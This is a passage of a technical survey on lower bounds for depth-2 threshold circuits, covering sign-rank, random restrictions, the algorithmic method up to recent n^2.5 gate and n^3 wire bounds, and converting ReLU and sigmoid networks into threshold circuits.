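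We can bound S from above using the spectral norm ‖M‖. For each coordinate i, the sum of M(x, y)·pᵢ(x)·qᵢ(y) over all x and y is at most ‖M‖·‖pᵢ‖·‖qᵢ‖, where pᵢ is the vector of values pᵢ(x) over all x, and qᵢ is the vector of values qᵢ(y) over all y. Summing over the r coordinates and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives S ≤ ‖M‖·N.

A lower bound on S requires that the inner products are not all tiny, but they may all be tiny at first. For example, the points (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) lie in nearly the same direction, so a vector close to (0, 1) is almost perpendicular to both. However, we can apply any invertible linear map to all the p(x) and the inverse of its transpose to all the q(y) without changing the inner products. Stretching the second coordinate by a factor of 100 moves the two points to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

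Forster's main lemma generalises this example. It provides a linear map that puts the points in a balanced position after we rescale them to length 1 again. In a balanced position, the squares ⟨p(x), q⟩² sum to exactly N/r over all rows for every unit vector q. This is an equal share for each of r perpendicular directions, since the squared lengths of the N points sum to N. The lemma requires any r of the points to be linearly independent, but a tiny shift of the points achieves this without changing any sign.

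The inner product of two unit vectors has absolute value at most 1, so its absolute value is at least its square. Each of the N columns therefore contributes at least N/r to S, so S is at least N²/r. Combining this with the upper bound gives N²/r ≤ ‖M‖·N, which is the theorem.

### Sign-rank as communication

The method also has a two-player version, with different rules from Nisan's protocol. In the unbounded-error model of Paturi and Simon (1986), each player has private random bits, and the players must answer correctly with probability greater than 1/2 on every input, even if only by an exponentially small margin. The number of bits they must exchange equals the base-2 logarithm of the sign-rank, up to an additive constant. It follows from Forster's theorem that they need at least d/2 bits for IP (Hatami, *COMP760, Summary of Lecture 8*). Paturi and Simon constructed functions requiring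 up to log n bits and sketched a counting argument that most functions require linearly many, but Forster's was the first linear bound for explicit functions.

For a THR∘MAJ circuit, the players again pick a gate at random with probability proportional to its weight. One player sends the gate's index and the value of a(x), using about log s + log(2Wd + 1) bits. The other player can then evaluate the gate without error, so the protocol keeps even a tiny advantage over random guessing.

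The random bits must be private. If the players shared a random string z, the first player could announce whether x = z, and the second could answer F(z, y) if they were equal and toss a fair coin otherwise. This protocol would be right slightly more than half the time for every function F, using only a constant number of bits.

### Circuits that make mistakes

Forster's argument tolerates some wrong entries. Razborov and Sherstov (2008), in *The Sign-Rank of AC0*, observe that after any h of the N² signs of M change, the sign-rank is still at least N²/(N‖M‖ + 2h). The reason is that each changed entry lowers the estimate of S by at most 2. If a circuit is wrong about IP on a fraction δ of inputs, its matrix therefore has sign-rank at least

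1/(2^(−d/2) + 2δ).

The bound changes little when the error rate δ is exponentially small, but it disappears when δ is constant. For d = 100 and W = 1, an error rate of one in a million lowers the bound from 5.6 × 10¹² gates to about 2,500. At an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a rank of at least about 50. A single gate can have rank 201, so the argument no longer rules out any circuit.

### A hard function that AND and OR gates compute easily

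IP contains parity, so it is also hard for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Razborov and Sherstov proved that a function can be hard for THR∘MAJ circuits even when small circuits of this type compute it. Their function takes two strings of m³ bits, each divided into m blocks of m² positions, and equals 1 when every block has a position where both strings have a 1. One layer of ANDs, one of ORs and a final AND compute it, so it belongs to depth-3 AC0 (the functions with polynomial-size circuits of this type and depth 3). Its sign-rank is 2^(Ω(m)), so a THR∘MAJ circuit with first-layer weights up to W needs 2^(Ω(m))/W gates. A sign-rank this large requires depth at least 3, because functions with AC0 circuits of depth 1 or 2 have at most polynomial sign-rank.

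Applying Forster's theorem directly to this function gives almost nothing. A random pair of strings almost surely has a common 1 in every block, so nearly all entries of the ±1 matrix are −1, and its spectral norm is close to N. But multiplying the entries by positive numbers can reduce the spectral norm, and it leaves the signs alone. Forster and colleagues had already extended the theorem to real matrices, with a loss that depends on the smallest entry. Razborov and Sherstov allow a few entries to be very small: if A has K entries and all but h of them are at least γ in absolute value, its sign-rank is at least

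γK/(‖A‖·√K + γh).

The hard part is finding suitable multipliers. Razborov and Sherstov start with a related function, the AND of m ORs on separate blocks of a single string. They look for a probability distribution on its inputs under which the function has no correlation with any parity of fewer than m/3 bits, while nearly every input still has a reasonable probability. By linear programming duality, such a distribution exists unless some low-degree polynomial matches the function too closely, and they prove that no such polynomial exists. They then build a matrix in which each entry is the function's value on a selection of bits from one string, with some of them flipped. Because the function has no correlation with small parities under the distribution, the reweighted matrix has a small spectral norm.

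Their bound is nearly optimal. Multiplying the numbers of common 1s in the m blocks gives a product that is at least 1 if every block has a common 1, and 0 otherwise, so 1/2 minus the product has the right sign everywhere. The product expands into m^(2m) terms, each a function of x times a function of y, so the sign-rank is at most m^(2m) + 1, or 2^(O(m log m)).

### Why large first-layer weights defeat the count

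The rank count works only if a(x) takes few values. If the first-layer weights can be exponentially large, one gate can test whether x ≥ y as binary numbers. Its 0/1 matrix has 1s on and below the diagonal and 0s above it, so it has full rank 2^d. The inequality for a circuit then allows a rank of 2^d per gate. Forster's theorem guarantees a rank of only 2^(d/2) for IP, so the count doesn't rule out a circuit with a single gate.

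In the ±1 form, the same staircase has sign-rank 2, because x − y + 1/2 has the right signs and rank 2. The test for x = y has sign-rank 3, because 1/2 − (x − y)² has the right signs and rank 3, even though its 0/1 matrix is the identity and has full rank. *Structure in Communication Complexity and Constant-Cost Complexity Classes* (2024) gives both values. These low-rank matrices cannot replace the gates in a circuit, because the output gate adds 0s and 1s, and substituting numbers such as x − y + 1/2 may give the weighted sum the wrong sign. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, but sign-rank can grow much faster when we combine functions.

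The AND of just two functions can have exponentially larger sign-rank than either one. In *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, Bun and Juvekar (2026) consider the function that tests whether two vectors of k integers have inner product at most 0. Subtracting 1/2 from the inner product gives a matrix with the right signs (up to the labelling of the answers) and rank at most k + 1. But when the integers can be as large as 2^(ck), for a suitable constant c, the AND of two independent copies of the test has sign-rank 2^(Ω(k)). Polynomial-size THR∘MAJ circuits can compute a single test on n bits, but they need 2^(Ω(√n)) gates to compute the AND of two copies.

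Bun and Juvekar show that any points and hyperplanes with the required signs must be exponentially close on average. Forster's argument turns any arrangement in r dimensions into one with an average distance of at least 1/r, so r must be exponentially large. To prove the closeness, Bun and Juvekar replace the integer vectors with unit vectors and average over rotations. This leaves a smooth function H(s, t) of the two inner products, which is negative when both s and t are negative, and positive in the other three quadrants.

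No polynomial has these signs near the origin, where its terms of lowest degree dominate. If that degree is even, these terms have equal values at (s, t) and (−s, −t), but the signs must differ in one pair of opposite quadrants. If it is odd, they have opposite values at (s, −t) and (−s, t), where both should be positive. But H is smooth enough for a polynomial to approximate it closely near the origin, so H must be exponentially small there. In high dimension, nearly all pairs of random unit vectors have inner products in that region. The full proof must also allow wrong signs very close to the boundaries, where rounding to integer vectors can change the answer.

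Another approach replaces rank with a measure that is small for staircases. A blocky matrix is a 0/1 matrix whose 1s form rectangles that share no rows or columns, like the rectangles from one round of cutting a staircase. The blocky rank of a matrix is the smallest number of blocky matrices whose weighted sum equals it. The halving procedure splits every staircase into a sum of at most d + 1 blocky matrices, so a weighted sum of s threshold gates has blocky rank at most s·(d + 1), whatever the weights.

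*Spiky Rank and Its Applications to Rigidity and Circuits* (Hambardzumyan, Myasnikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to ReLU gates by letting each rectangle contain any rank-1 matrix. Most N by N Boolean matrices have a spiky rank of order N/log N, but the best lower bounds for explicit matrices are only of order log N. For IP, the paper proves only that the spiky rank is between d/log d and 2^((1−δ)d) for some constant δ > 0. This lower bound is too small to give a useful circuit bound, even for circuits that output the weighted sum without a final threshold.

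### Small THR∘THR circuits with exponential sign-rank

Chattopadhyay and Mande found a function for which large weights in both layers make an exponential difference in circuit size. Its inputs are two strings, x and y, each divided into ℓ blocks of about ℓ^(1/3) + log ℓ bits. The function outputs 1 if the last block in which the strings are equal has an odd number, and 0 if that number is even or no block is equal. For example, with three blocks of two bits, x = 01 11 10 and y = 01 11 00 agree in the first two blocks and differ in the third. The last equal block is number 2, so the output is 0.

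A small THR∘THR circuit computes this function. To test whether two blocks are equal, it treats them as binary numbers X and Y and subtracts the output of the gate for X ≥ Y + 1 from the output of the gate for X ≥ Y. The difference is 1 when X = Y and 0 otherwise. The output gate gives block i the weight 2^i if i is odd and −2^i if i is even, and tests whether the total is positive. The last equal block outweighs all earlier ones together, so the sign of its weight determines the output. In the example the total is 2 − 4 = −2, so the output is 0. The circuit has 2ℓ first-layer gates, fewer than the number of input bits.

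Yet Chattopadhyay and Mande prove that the function has sign-rank 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))), where n is the total number of input bits, so any THR∘MAJ circuit for it needs 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))) gates. The bound depends on the doubling weights. For a plain majority vote over equality tests, the players in the unbounded-error model could pick a test at random and evaluate it with error below 1/n², using O(log n) bits, and their advantage over random guessing would exceed that error. With the weights 2^i, the advantage can be exponentially small, and therefore smaller than the error.

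As in Razborov and Sherstov's proof, the task is to find multipliers that reduce the spectral norm without making many entries tiny. Here each entry depends only on the positions where x and y differ, so the spectral norm is proportional to the function's largest correlation with a parity of those positions. If no good multipliers exist, then by duality some weighted sum of parities, with total weight 1, represents the function fairly well.

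Chattopadhyay and Mande show that no such sum exists. They first average over all inputs with the same pattern of equal and unequal blocks, which turns the parities into ORs of block-level variables, with a small error. Fixing a random half of these variables then determines nearly all ORs of many variables. This leaves a polynomial of degree below ℓ^(1/3) that must still indicate whether the last equal block is odd-numbered or even-numbered. They divide the remaining variables into groups of about 10·ℓ^(2/3) and show that with each further group, the polynomial must take a value about twice as large, with the opposite sign. After roughly ℓ^(1/3)/80 groups, its value exceeds what a total weight of 1 allows. Since n is about 2ℓ^(4/3), the exponent ℓ^(1/3) is of order n^(1/4).

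The magnitude of the first-layer weights therefore matters when the output weights are unrestricted, unlike in MAJ∘THR circuits. The example also shows that a linear-size THR∘THR circuit can compute a function with exponential sign-rank, so exponential sign-rank alone does not prove that a function needs large THR∘THR circuits. In particular, the bound of 2^(d/2) on the sign-rank of IP does not rule out small THR∘THR circuits for IP.

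The table gives the bounds for IP, up to lower-order corrections, where W is the limit on the restricted weights.

| Circuit | Limited weights | Method | First-layer gates needed for IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAJ∘THR | output gate | correlation of a single gate | 2^(d/2)/(√2·Wd) |
| THR∘MAJ | first layer | sign-rank of the whole matrix | 2^(d/2)/(2Wd + 1) |
| THR∘THR | none | neither method applies | no exponential bound known |

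## What is known when no weight is limited

Both arguments that gave exponential bounds for IP fail for THR∘THR circuits, because no single gate has to correlate with the function and small circuits can have exponential sign-rank. The known lower bounds for these circuits are polynomial and are for functions other than IP. Some come from fixing most of the input bits at random, and the larger ones come from algorithms that analyse circuits slightly faster than brute force.

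The known lower bound for IP itself is only linear. Kane and Williams credit Groeger and Turán, and also Roychowdhury, Orlitsky and Siu, with proving that threshold circuits of any depth need on the order of d gates for IP. A bound that holds at every depth cannot exceed 2d + 1, because the depth-3 circuit that counts common 1s has that many gates. Amano constructs THR∘THR circuits for IP with O(1.682^d) gates, compared with O(1.899^d) when the output weights are small. For d = 100, the linear bound therefore cannot exclude a depth-2 circuit with 201 gates, while Amano's construction has around 4 × 10²². Random restrictions give a bound of only order √d for IP, which is weaker than the linear one.

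### Fixing most of the inputs at random

A random restriction picks k of the n input bits to stay live and sets the others by coin flips. Some gates then have the same output for every setting of the live bits, so we can replace them with constants. An AND gate becomes constant when one of its inputs is 0. A threshold gate becomes constant when the fixed bits put its weighted sum so far from the threshold that no setting of the live bits can move it across.

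Kane and Williams proved that, after a random restriction that leaves k of its n input bits free, a threshold gate stays non-constant with probability O(k/√n), whatever its weights. Their proof uses a lemma of Littlewood and Offord: if at least r of the weights are at least as large in magnitude as the length of an interval, the random weighted sum lands in that interval with probability O(1/√r).

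Chen and colleagues have a shorter proof. In essence, they negate some inputs so that no weight is negative, then start from the all-zeros string and change the bits to 1 one at a time, in random order. The weighted sum never falls, so the gate switches from 0 to 1 at most once. They then choose a stretch of k consecutive changes, fix the bits changed before it to 1 and those changed after it to 0, and leave the k bits in the stretch live. If the stretch's starting point follows the distribution of the number of heads in n − k coin flips, this is exactly a random restriction. The gate can remain non-constant only if it switches within the stretch, which happens for at most k starting points, each with probability at most about 0.8/√(n − k). With n = 10,000 and k = 10, a gate remains non-constant with probability at most 8%.

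The lemma is tight up to a constant factor. A majority gate remains non-constant whenever the fixed bits are close to a tie, which happens with probability of order k/√n for small k.

Parity is the easiest application. Suppose a depth-2 circuit has far fewer than √n gates, and all but two randomly chosen input bits are fixed at random. Usually every first-layer gate then depends on at most one live bit, so the circuit reduces to a single threshold gate on the two live bits. Parity reduces to the parity of those two bits or its negation, which a single threshold gate matches on at most three of the four inputs. So a circuit that agrees with parity on 99% of inputs needs on the order of √n gates.

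Kane and Williams show that √n gates are also enough to compute parity on 99% of inputs. On that share of inputs, the number of 1s differs from n/2 by at most a constant multiple of √n, and the alternating sum only has to be correct in that range. Parity is therefore too easy to give a superlinear lower bound. A better candidate has to remain hard even when all but very few of the input bits are fixed.

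### Andreev's function

Andreev's function (1987) has this property because its input contains the truth table of another function. The first half of the n input bits is a table x with 2^k = n/2 entries. The second half is split into k groups of equal size, whose parities form a k-bit address. The function outputs the table entry at that address.

When n = 8, the table has four entries and there are two groups of two bits. If the table is 0110 and the groups are 10 and 11, the parities are 1 and 0, which form the address 10, or 2 in decimal. Entry 2 of the table, counting from 0, is 1, so the function outputs 1.

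Kane and Williams fix the table at random and then fix all but one bit in each group. The parity of each group now equals its unfixed bit or that bit's negation, so the k unfixed bits can still produce every address. The remaining circuit must compute a function of k bits whose truth table is the random string x, possibly with some inputs negated.

Now they count. Small circuits compute so few functions that nearly all functions of k bits need on the order of 2^k/k² gates, which here is n/log² n up to a constant. But the restriction leaves only a fraction O(log n/√n) of the first-layer gates non-constant. (Kane and Williams prove the lemma for restrictions with one live bit per group, as they need here.) The original circuit must have had at least about

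(n/log² n) · (√n/log n) = n^(3/2)/log³ n

gates. Before this result, it was open whether every function in nondeterministic time 2^(O(n)) had THR∘THR circuits with O(n) gates.

To count wires, they also remove gates that depend on just one live bit, since a single wire can replace such a gate. A gate with w inputs survives this stricter test with probability O(w·(k/n)^(3/2)). Summing this over all gates and again requiring n/log² n survivors gives a lower bound of about n^(5/2)/log^(7/2) n wires.

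Both bounds also hold on average. A circuit that agrees with Andreev's function on a fraction 1/2 + ε of inputs needs on the order of ε³n^(3/2)/log³ n gates, provided ε is well above √(log n/n). That range is close to the best possible, because one majority gate over the table already has an advantage of order 1/√n. If the table has more 1s than 0s, a random entry is more likely to be 1. This bound applies to whole circuits, unlike the correlation bound for IP, which applies to single gates. Kane and Williams also modify the function by encoding the table with an error-correcting code. The modified function is in P, and they prove the same gate and wire bounds for it even against a majority vote of THR∘THR circuits.

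Andreev's function has THR∘THR circuits with O(n³/log n) gates, so it has no superpolynomial lower bound. The proof cannot give a bound above about n^1.5, because the restricted function never needs more than about n gates, since its table has to fit into the input, and the restriction lemma contributes at most another factor of √n.

### Lower bounds from faster algorithms

The known gate lower bounds beyond n^1.5 are for functions not known to be in P. They use Ryan Williams's algorithmic method, which derives a lower bound from an algorithm that takes circuits as its input. The method's first major success was a proof that NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) does not have polynomial-size ACC circuits, which consist of a constant number of layers of AND, OR and modular counting gates. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011) describes that proof from the point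 of view of someone trying to find it.

The algorithm has to estimate the fraction of inputs on which a given circuit outputs 1. Brute force evaluates the circuit on all 2^n inputs. The method needs only a very modest saving over brute force, by a superpolynomial factor, for a running time of 2^n/n^(ω(1)).

The lower bound follows by contradiction. Suppose that every function in E^NP has small circuits of the kind in question. By the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, there is a problem that nondeterministic machines can solve in about 2^n steps but not in noticeably fewer. Each yes-instance has a proof of roughly 2^n bits that a verifier can check by reading a couple of bits at random positions. An algorithm can find the alphabetically first valid proof bit by bit, using an NP oracle to check whether any valid proof starts with the bits found so far. So the function that maps a position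 to the proof bit at that position is in E^NP, and by assumption it has a small circuit.

A machine can now guess that circuit instead of the whole proof, combine it with the verifier's test, and run the fast algorithm to estimate how often the test passes. This takes noticeably less than 2^n time in total, which contradicts the hierarchy theorem.

For THR∘THR, Chen and colleagues use a version in which the verifier reads two proof bits, a and b. They then need to analyse only the exclusive or (XOR) of two circuits. An estimate for XOR also gives one for AND, because a AND b equals (a + b − (a XOR b))/2.

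The resulting hard function is much less explicit than Andreev's, because computing it means searching for an exponentially long proof with an NP oracle. In its standard form, the method also guarantees hardness only at infinitely many input lengths, and only against circuits that are correct on every input.

### The quadratic barrier

In 2016, Tamaki and, independently, Alman, Chan and Williams proved lower bounds of n^(2−ε) gates for functions in E^NP, for any constant ε > 0. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR* (Nag, 2026) gives Tamaki's bound in a slightly sharper form, n²/log^b n for some constant b.

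Chen and colleagues sketch the algorithm behind these results for a symmetric (SYM) output gate, which depends only on how many of the m first-layer gates output 1. The algorithm estimates this number by counting the 1s among a random half of the gates and doubling the result. The estimate is usually within about √m of the true number, so only about √m totals remain possible, and a polynomial modulo 2 of degree about √m can tell them apart. The algorithm finds the count in the random half the same way, using a quarter of the gates, and so on. The result is a random polynomial of degree √m, up to logarithmic factors, that gives the right answer on any fixed input with high probability.

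The algorithm then writes each threshold gate as a sum of exact threshold gates and expands the polynomial into a sum of products of these exact gates. A product of exact gates is again an exact gate, because for integers A and B, the conditions A = 0 and B = 0 both hold exactly when M·A + B = 0, if M is larger than the maximum of |B|. So the circuit becomes one long sum of exact gates.

Williams had shown in 2014 that fast matrix multiplication can tabulate a sum of up to 2^(n/100) such gates on all 2^n inputs in 2^n·poly(n) time, so even a sum that long takes only poly(n) time per input on average. To beat brute force, the algorithm sets aside a small group of n^δ input bits, adds up the values for all settings of that group inside the formula, and makes a table only for the other n − n^δ bits. The polynomial gives answers modulo 2, so adding them would give only the parity of the number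 of accepted inputs. A polynomial of Beigel and Tarui fixes this by turning an answer modulo 2 into the same answer modulo a large power of 2.

This works as long as the degree √m is smaller than n by a factor of a small power of n. Once m reaches n², the expansion can have more than 2^n terms, and the saving disappears.

### Reaching n^2.5 gates

Chen and colleagues passed this barrier in March 2026 by proving that, for every ε > 0, some function in E^NP has no THR∘THR circuits with n^(2.5−ε) gates. The extra factor of √n comes from Kane and Williams's restriction lemma.

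1. They keep n^(ε/10) input bits live and call each setting of the other bits a column. By the lemma, there are positions for the live bits such that, in all but a fraction n^(−ε/3) of columns, at most n^(2−ε/2) gates are non-constant. A deterministic search finds such positions in about 2^(n/2) steps, well within the time limit. In these good columns the circuit is small enough for the older algorithm.

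2. Different columns have different surviving gates, and there are almost 2^n columns. Building a separate polynomial for every column would take longer than brute force. Chen and colleagues get around this by showing that a short list of polynomials covers all the good columns.

3. To see why, consider a column with a million gates, of which 10,000 are non-constant. Doubling the count from a random half can easily be off by 1,000. But the outputs of the constant gates are known once the column is fixed, so we can compute their share of the error exactly and subtract it. The remaining error comes from the 10,000 other gates and is typically at most about 100. The polynomial therefore needs only a low degree, and it depends on the column only through the correction, which is a single integer.

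4. There is one correction for each of about 2 log n rounds of halving, and each has polynomially many possible values. This gives at most n^(10 log n) polynomials for each choice of the random bits, which is far fewer than the number of columns.

5. The algorithm runs the older method on every polynomial in the list and stores the results for all columns. For each good column, it computes the corrections and looks up the matching entry. It ignores the bad columns, which adds an error that tends to zero as n grows.

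This algorithm runs in time about 2^(n−n^(ε/100)). It only estimates the fraction of inputs accepted, while the older algorithms count them exactly, but an estimate is enough for the algorithmic method.

A general THR output gate takes more work because its weights can be exponentially large. Chen and colleagues first split it into exact threshold gates. They then replace an equation between huge integers with many equations modulo small primes, all of which hold if the original holds and only a few of which hold if it fails. Each of these smaller tests depends on a count with polynomial weights. The output gate is then approximately a weighted sum of simple functions, each using only a constant number of counts, and the list of polynomials works for these functions.

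The exponent is 2.5 because the polynomial method handles up to about n² surviving gates, and the restriction lets the original circuit be larger by a factor of about √n. The result of Alman, Chan and Williams is still stronger in one respect, since it applies to circuits with up to n^(2−ε) threshold gates in the bottom layer, any number of threshold gates in the next layer, and a subexponential-size AC0 circuit on top.

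### Counting wires instead of gates

A lower bound on gates implies little about wires. If G is the number of first-layer gates and W the number of wires, then G ≤ W ≤ (n + 1)·G in a circuit with no repeated wires. A lower bound of n^2.5 gates therefore implies only n^2.5 wires, which Kane and Williams had already proved, up to logarithmic factors, for a function in P. A lower bound of n³ wires implies only about n² gates.

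In September 2026, Nag adapted the approach of Chen and colleagues to wires by changing which bits stay live. An average input bit has W/n wires, so some k bits together touch at most about kW/n gates, and every other gate is constant in every column. With k of order log n and W slightly below n³, slightly fewer than n² gates remain, which the polynomial method can handle. No bad columns need to be discarded, because the bound on touched gates holds however the other bits are set.

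Nag proves that E^NP contains a function that THR∘THR circuits with fewer than about n³/log⁹ n wires cannot compute correctly on more than a 1/2 + ε fraction of inputs, for any fixed ε > 0. If ε instead shrinks like n^(−c), the bound is about n³/log¹² n. Both bounds hold at every sufficiently large input length. Nag gets this and the average-case hardness from a stronger version of the algorithmic method, due to Chen, Lyu and Williams.

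In a comment on the first version of Nag's report, the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich relayed readers' concerns that language models seemed to have written the whole text, that it was extremely hard to read, and that its abstract did not mention Chen and colleagues, whose approach it follows. Nag rewrote the paper and added the credit, leaving the theorems unchanged. The proof assistant Lean has also verified the theorem for fixed advantage, assuming nine statements quoted from earlier papers. Readers still have to check that those nine statements are correct and that the Lean versions match them.

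Nag has since announced a second paper that raises the wire bound to n^(7/2)/polylog(n), with a Lean version in progress. The proof combines the two savings. A gate counts only if its output depends on the live bits, and a wire to one of them is not enough. This leaves W/n^(3/2) gates, up to logarithmic factors, and setting that equal to n² gives W = n^(7/2). Since a gate has at most about n wires, the same theorem implies a bound of n^(5/2)/polylog(n) gates, now in the average case.

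| Work | Lower bound for THR∘THR | Hard function in | Type of hardness | Input lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and Williams | n^(3/2)/log³ n gates; n^(5/2)/log^(7/2) n wires | P | average case | all for which the function is defined |
| Tamaki; Alman, Chan and Williams | n^(2−ε) gates | E^NP | worst case | infinitely many |
| Chen and colleagues | n^(2.5−ε) gates | E^NP | worst case | infinitely many |
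| Nag, first paper | n³/log⁹ n wires | E^NP | average case | all large enough |
| Nag, second paper | n^(7/2)/polylog(n) wires; n^(5/2)/polylog(n) gates | E^NP | average case | all large enough |

The average-case entries are for a fixed advantage over guessing, and all bounds are up to constant factors.

### What a superpolynomial bound would take

Every function in E^NP could still have THR∘THR circuits with n³ gates, as far as these theorems show. The techniques behind them seem close to their limits, since the restriction lemma is tight for majority gates and the polynomial method stops at n² surviving gates. Getting a superpolynomial bound from the algorithmic method would require a nontrivial algorithm for THR∘THR circuits of every polynomial size.

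In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithmic breakthrough on a different problem, a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-variable clauses is satisfiable, takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm works for clauses of any fixed size, also counts the solutions, and takes time 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) up to a polynomial factor. It therefore also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), under which the exponent approaches n as the clauses get longer.

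No lower bound for THR∘THR appears to have come from this so far. Applying it directly would cover only circuits of barely more than linear size, while the existing bounds are already at n^2.5. This is because the usual way to turn a circuit into a formula adds at least one variable per gate, and with N variables in total, the running time is below 2^n only if N is less than about n·√(log n)/log log n.

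The refutation removes one reason for pessimism about satisfiability algorithms. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Schneider pointed out in *A Satisfiability Algorithm for Sparse Depth Two Threshold Circuits* (2013) that solving satisfiability for superlinear-size depth-2 threshold circuits in time 2^((1−δ)n), for a constant δ > 0, would refute SETH. Such an algorithm no longer conflicts with a popular conjecture. But the algorithmic method does not need so large a saving, and Chen and colleagues proved their bound without it.

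The new algorithm is also useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its best version does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. This would not matter for lower bounds, because the algorithmic method uses only running times as n goes to infinity.

A more promising simplification is to analyse only circuits with small weights in both layers. This would be enough because a nontrivial algorithm that estimates acceptance probabilities to within an inverse polynomial exists for polynomial-size THR∘THR circuits if and only if one exists for polynomial-size MAJ∘MAJ circuits. Exponential lower bounds against MAJ∘MAJ circuits have been known since Hajnal and colleagues presented theirs in 1987, but the proofs work by showing that IP is hard for these circuits, and nobody has turned that into a fast way to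 estimate how often a given circuit outputs 1.

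## Replacing real-valued neurons by threshold gates

The transfer to networks starts from the exponential lower bounds for IP, which apply to circuits with small weights in one layer. The first step keeps the inputs as bits and requires the network to be correct on every input by some margin. Such a network differs from a threshold circuit only in having real-valued neurons, and a group of threshold gates can approximate each neuron closely enough to preserve the network's answers.

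### A staircase for each neuron

Suppose a depth-2 network for IP has m neurons, and its weights and biases are at most C in absolute value. Since the input has 2d bits, each neuron applies its activation function σ to a number between −(2d + 1)C and (2d + 1)C. On this interval we can approximate σ by a staircase, a function that is constant except for finitely many jumps. ReLU and the sigmoid never decrease, so a staircase with steps of height h can stay within h/2 of them. It needs about V/h steps, where V is the total rise of σ over the interval. Each step is h times the output of a threshold gate that has the neuron's weights and switches at the jump.

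The right height h depends on how much error the output can tolerate, which is anything less than γ/2 when the margin is γ. The output is a weighted sum of m neurons with weights of at most C, so an error of h/2 per neuron changes it by at most mCh/2. This is less than γ/2 if h is slightly less than γ/(mC), which takes about VmC/γ gates per neuron and Vm²C/γ gates in total.

In a network with width 1,000, d = 100, weights up to 10 and a margin of 1/2, the input to a neuron's activation function lies between −2,010 and 2,010. The staircases must be accurate to within 1/40,000, so their steps have height 1/20,000. A ReLU neuron rises from 0 to at most 2,010, so it needs about 40 million steps, and the whole network needs about 40 billion gates. A sigmoid neuron rises by less than 1 however wide the interval is, so 20,000 steps per neuron are enough, for a total of 20 million gates.

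Safran and colleagues prove a similar result for almost any activation function σ in use, including discontinuous ones. They approximate σ by a staircase that stays constant until σ differs from it by more than the tolerance, then jumps to the current value of σ. Each jump accounts for at least the tolerance in the total variation of σ, which is the sum of all its rises and falls, so the number of steps is polynomial if the total variation is. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a neuron with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on maps every input string to a different integer. With an activation function that oscillates enough, that one neuron could compute any Boolean function.

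### The width that IP requires

If the output weights of the ReLU network in the example are integers, its staircases give a MAJ∘THR circuit with 4 × 10¹⁰ hidden gates and output weights of at most 10. With such weights, a circuit for IP needs about 8 × 10¹¹ hidden gates when d = 100, so the network cannot compute IP with a margin of 1/2. But this way of counting is wasteful because the number of gates grows with the square of the width, so the argument stops working once the network has about 4,500 neurons.

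A finer staircase has more gates, but each of them also contributes less to the output. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* takes advantage of this in a version of the discriminator lemma for sigmoid circuits. The original lemma needs a sum that stays away from zero, and here the margin guarantees that. Suppose that m neurons with outputs between 0 and 1 and output weights of at most C compute a balanced function with margin γ. Then, for some neuron, a threshold gate with that neuron's weights has correlation of about γ/(mC) or more with the function, however fine the staircase. For neurons whose activation rises by V, the guarantee becomes γ/(mCV). Since no threshold gate has a correlation with IP much above √2·d·2^(−d/2), the width must satisfy

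m ≥ γ·2^(d/2)/(√2·d·C·V),

up to lower-order terms. The output weights no longer have to be integers.

| d = 100, weights up to 10, margin 1/2 | ReLU | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Rise V of the activation | at most 2,010 | below 1 |
| Threshold gates that imitate 1,000 neurons | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Width needed for IP, from counting gates | about 4,500 | about 200,000 |
| Width needed for IP, from total output weight | about 2 × 10⁸ | about 4 × 10¹¹ |

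For ReLU, V is at most (2d + 1)C, so the width must be at least 2^(d/2) divided by a polynomial in d, C and 1/γ. IP therefore needs exponential width in depth-2 ReLU and sigmoid networks if the weights are polynomial and the margin is at least an inverse polynomial.

### More than one hidden layer

The general form of the replacement dates from 1991, when Maass, Schnitger and Sontag's *On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits* compared the two models at every constant depth. Its sigmoid circuits also have a sigmoid at the output, which makes little difference because the sigmoid is increasing and preserves the order of the outputs. The circuits must have a margin of at least an inverse polynomial, since otherwise an arbitrarily small change in any gate's output could reverse the answer. Under this condition, sigmoid circuits and threshold circuits of the same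 depth, both with polynomial size and polynomial weights, compute the same Boolean functions.

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* derives a size estimate from the proof. A sigmoid circuit with depth k, size s, weights up to W and margin γ can be converted into a threshold circuit of the same depth with about (Ws)^k/γ gates, up to logarithmic factors. The depth is in the exponent because each further layer can multiply an error by up to Ws/4 (the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4), so the staircases that replace the sigmoids near the input have to be finer. At depth 3, a circuit with 1,000 neurons, weights up to 10 and a margin of 1/2 could require about 2 × 10¹² threshold gates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

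Sigmoid neurons can replace threshold gates with little overhead. Multiplying a gate's integer weights by a factor of order log²(sW), and moving its threshold to halfway between two integers, brings the sigmoid's output very close to 0 or 1. The number of gates and the depth stay the same.

Some increase in size is unavoidable in the other direction. Maass and colleagues give the example of deciding whether exactly one of two n-bit strings has a majority of 1s. Let u and v be the numbers of 1s in the two strings, shifted so that their signs show whether each string has a majority of 1s, and scaled down to be close to zero. Exactly one string has a majority of 1s when u and v have opposite signs, which is equivalent to |u − v| > |u + v|. Near a point where the sigmoid σ curves upwards, the sum of its values at equal distances to the left and right of that point grows with the distance. Two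 neurons can therefore measure |u − v| and two more |u + v|, and the output gate compares them. The circuit has five gates whatever the value of n, with small weights and a margin of order 1/n².

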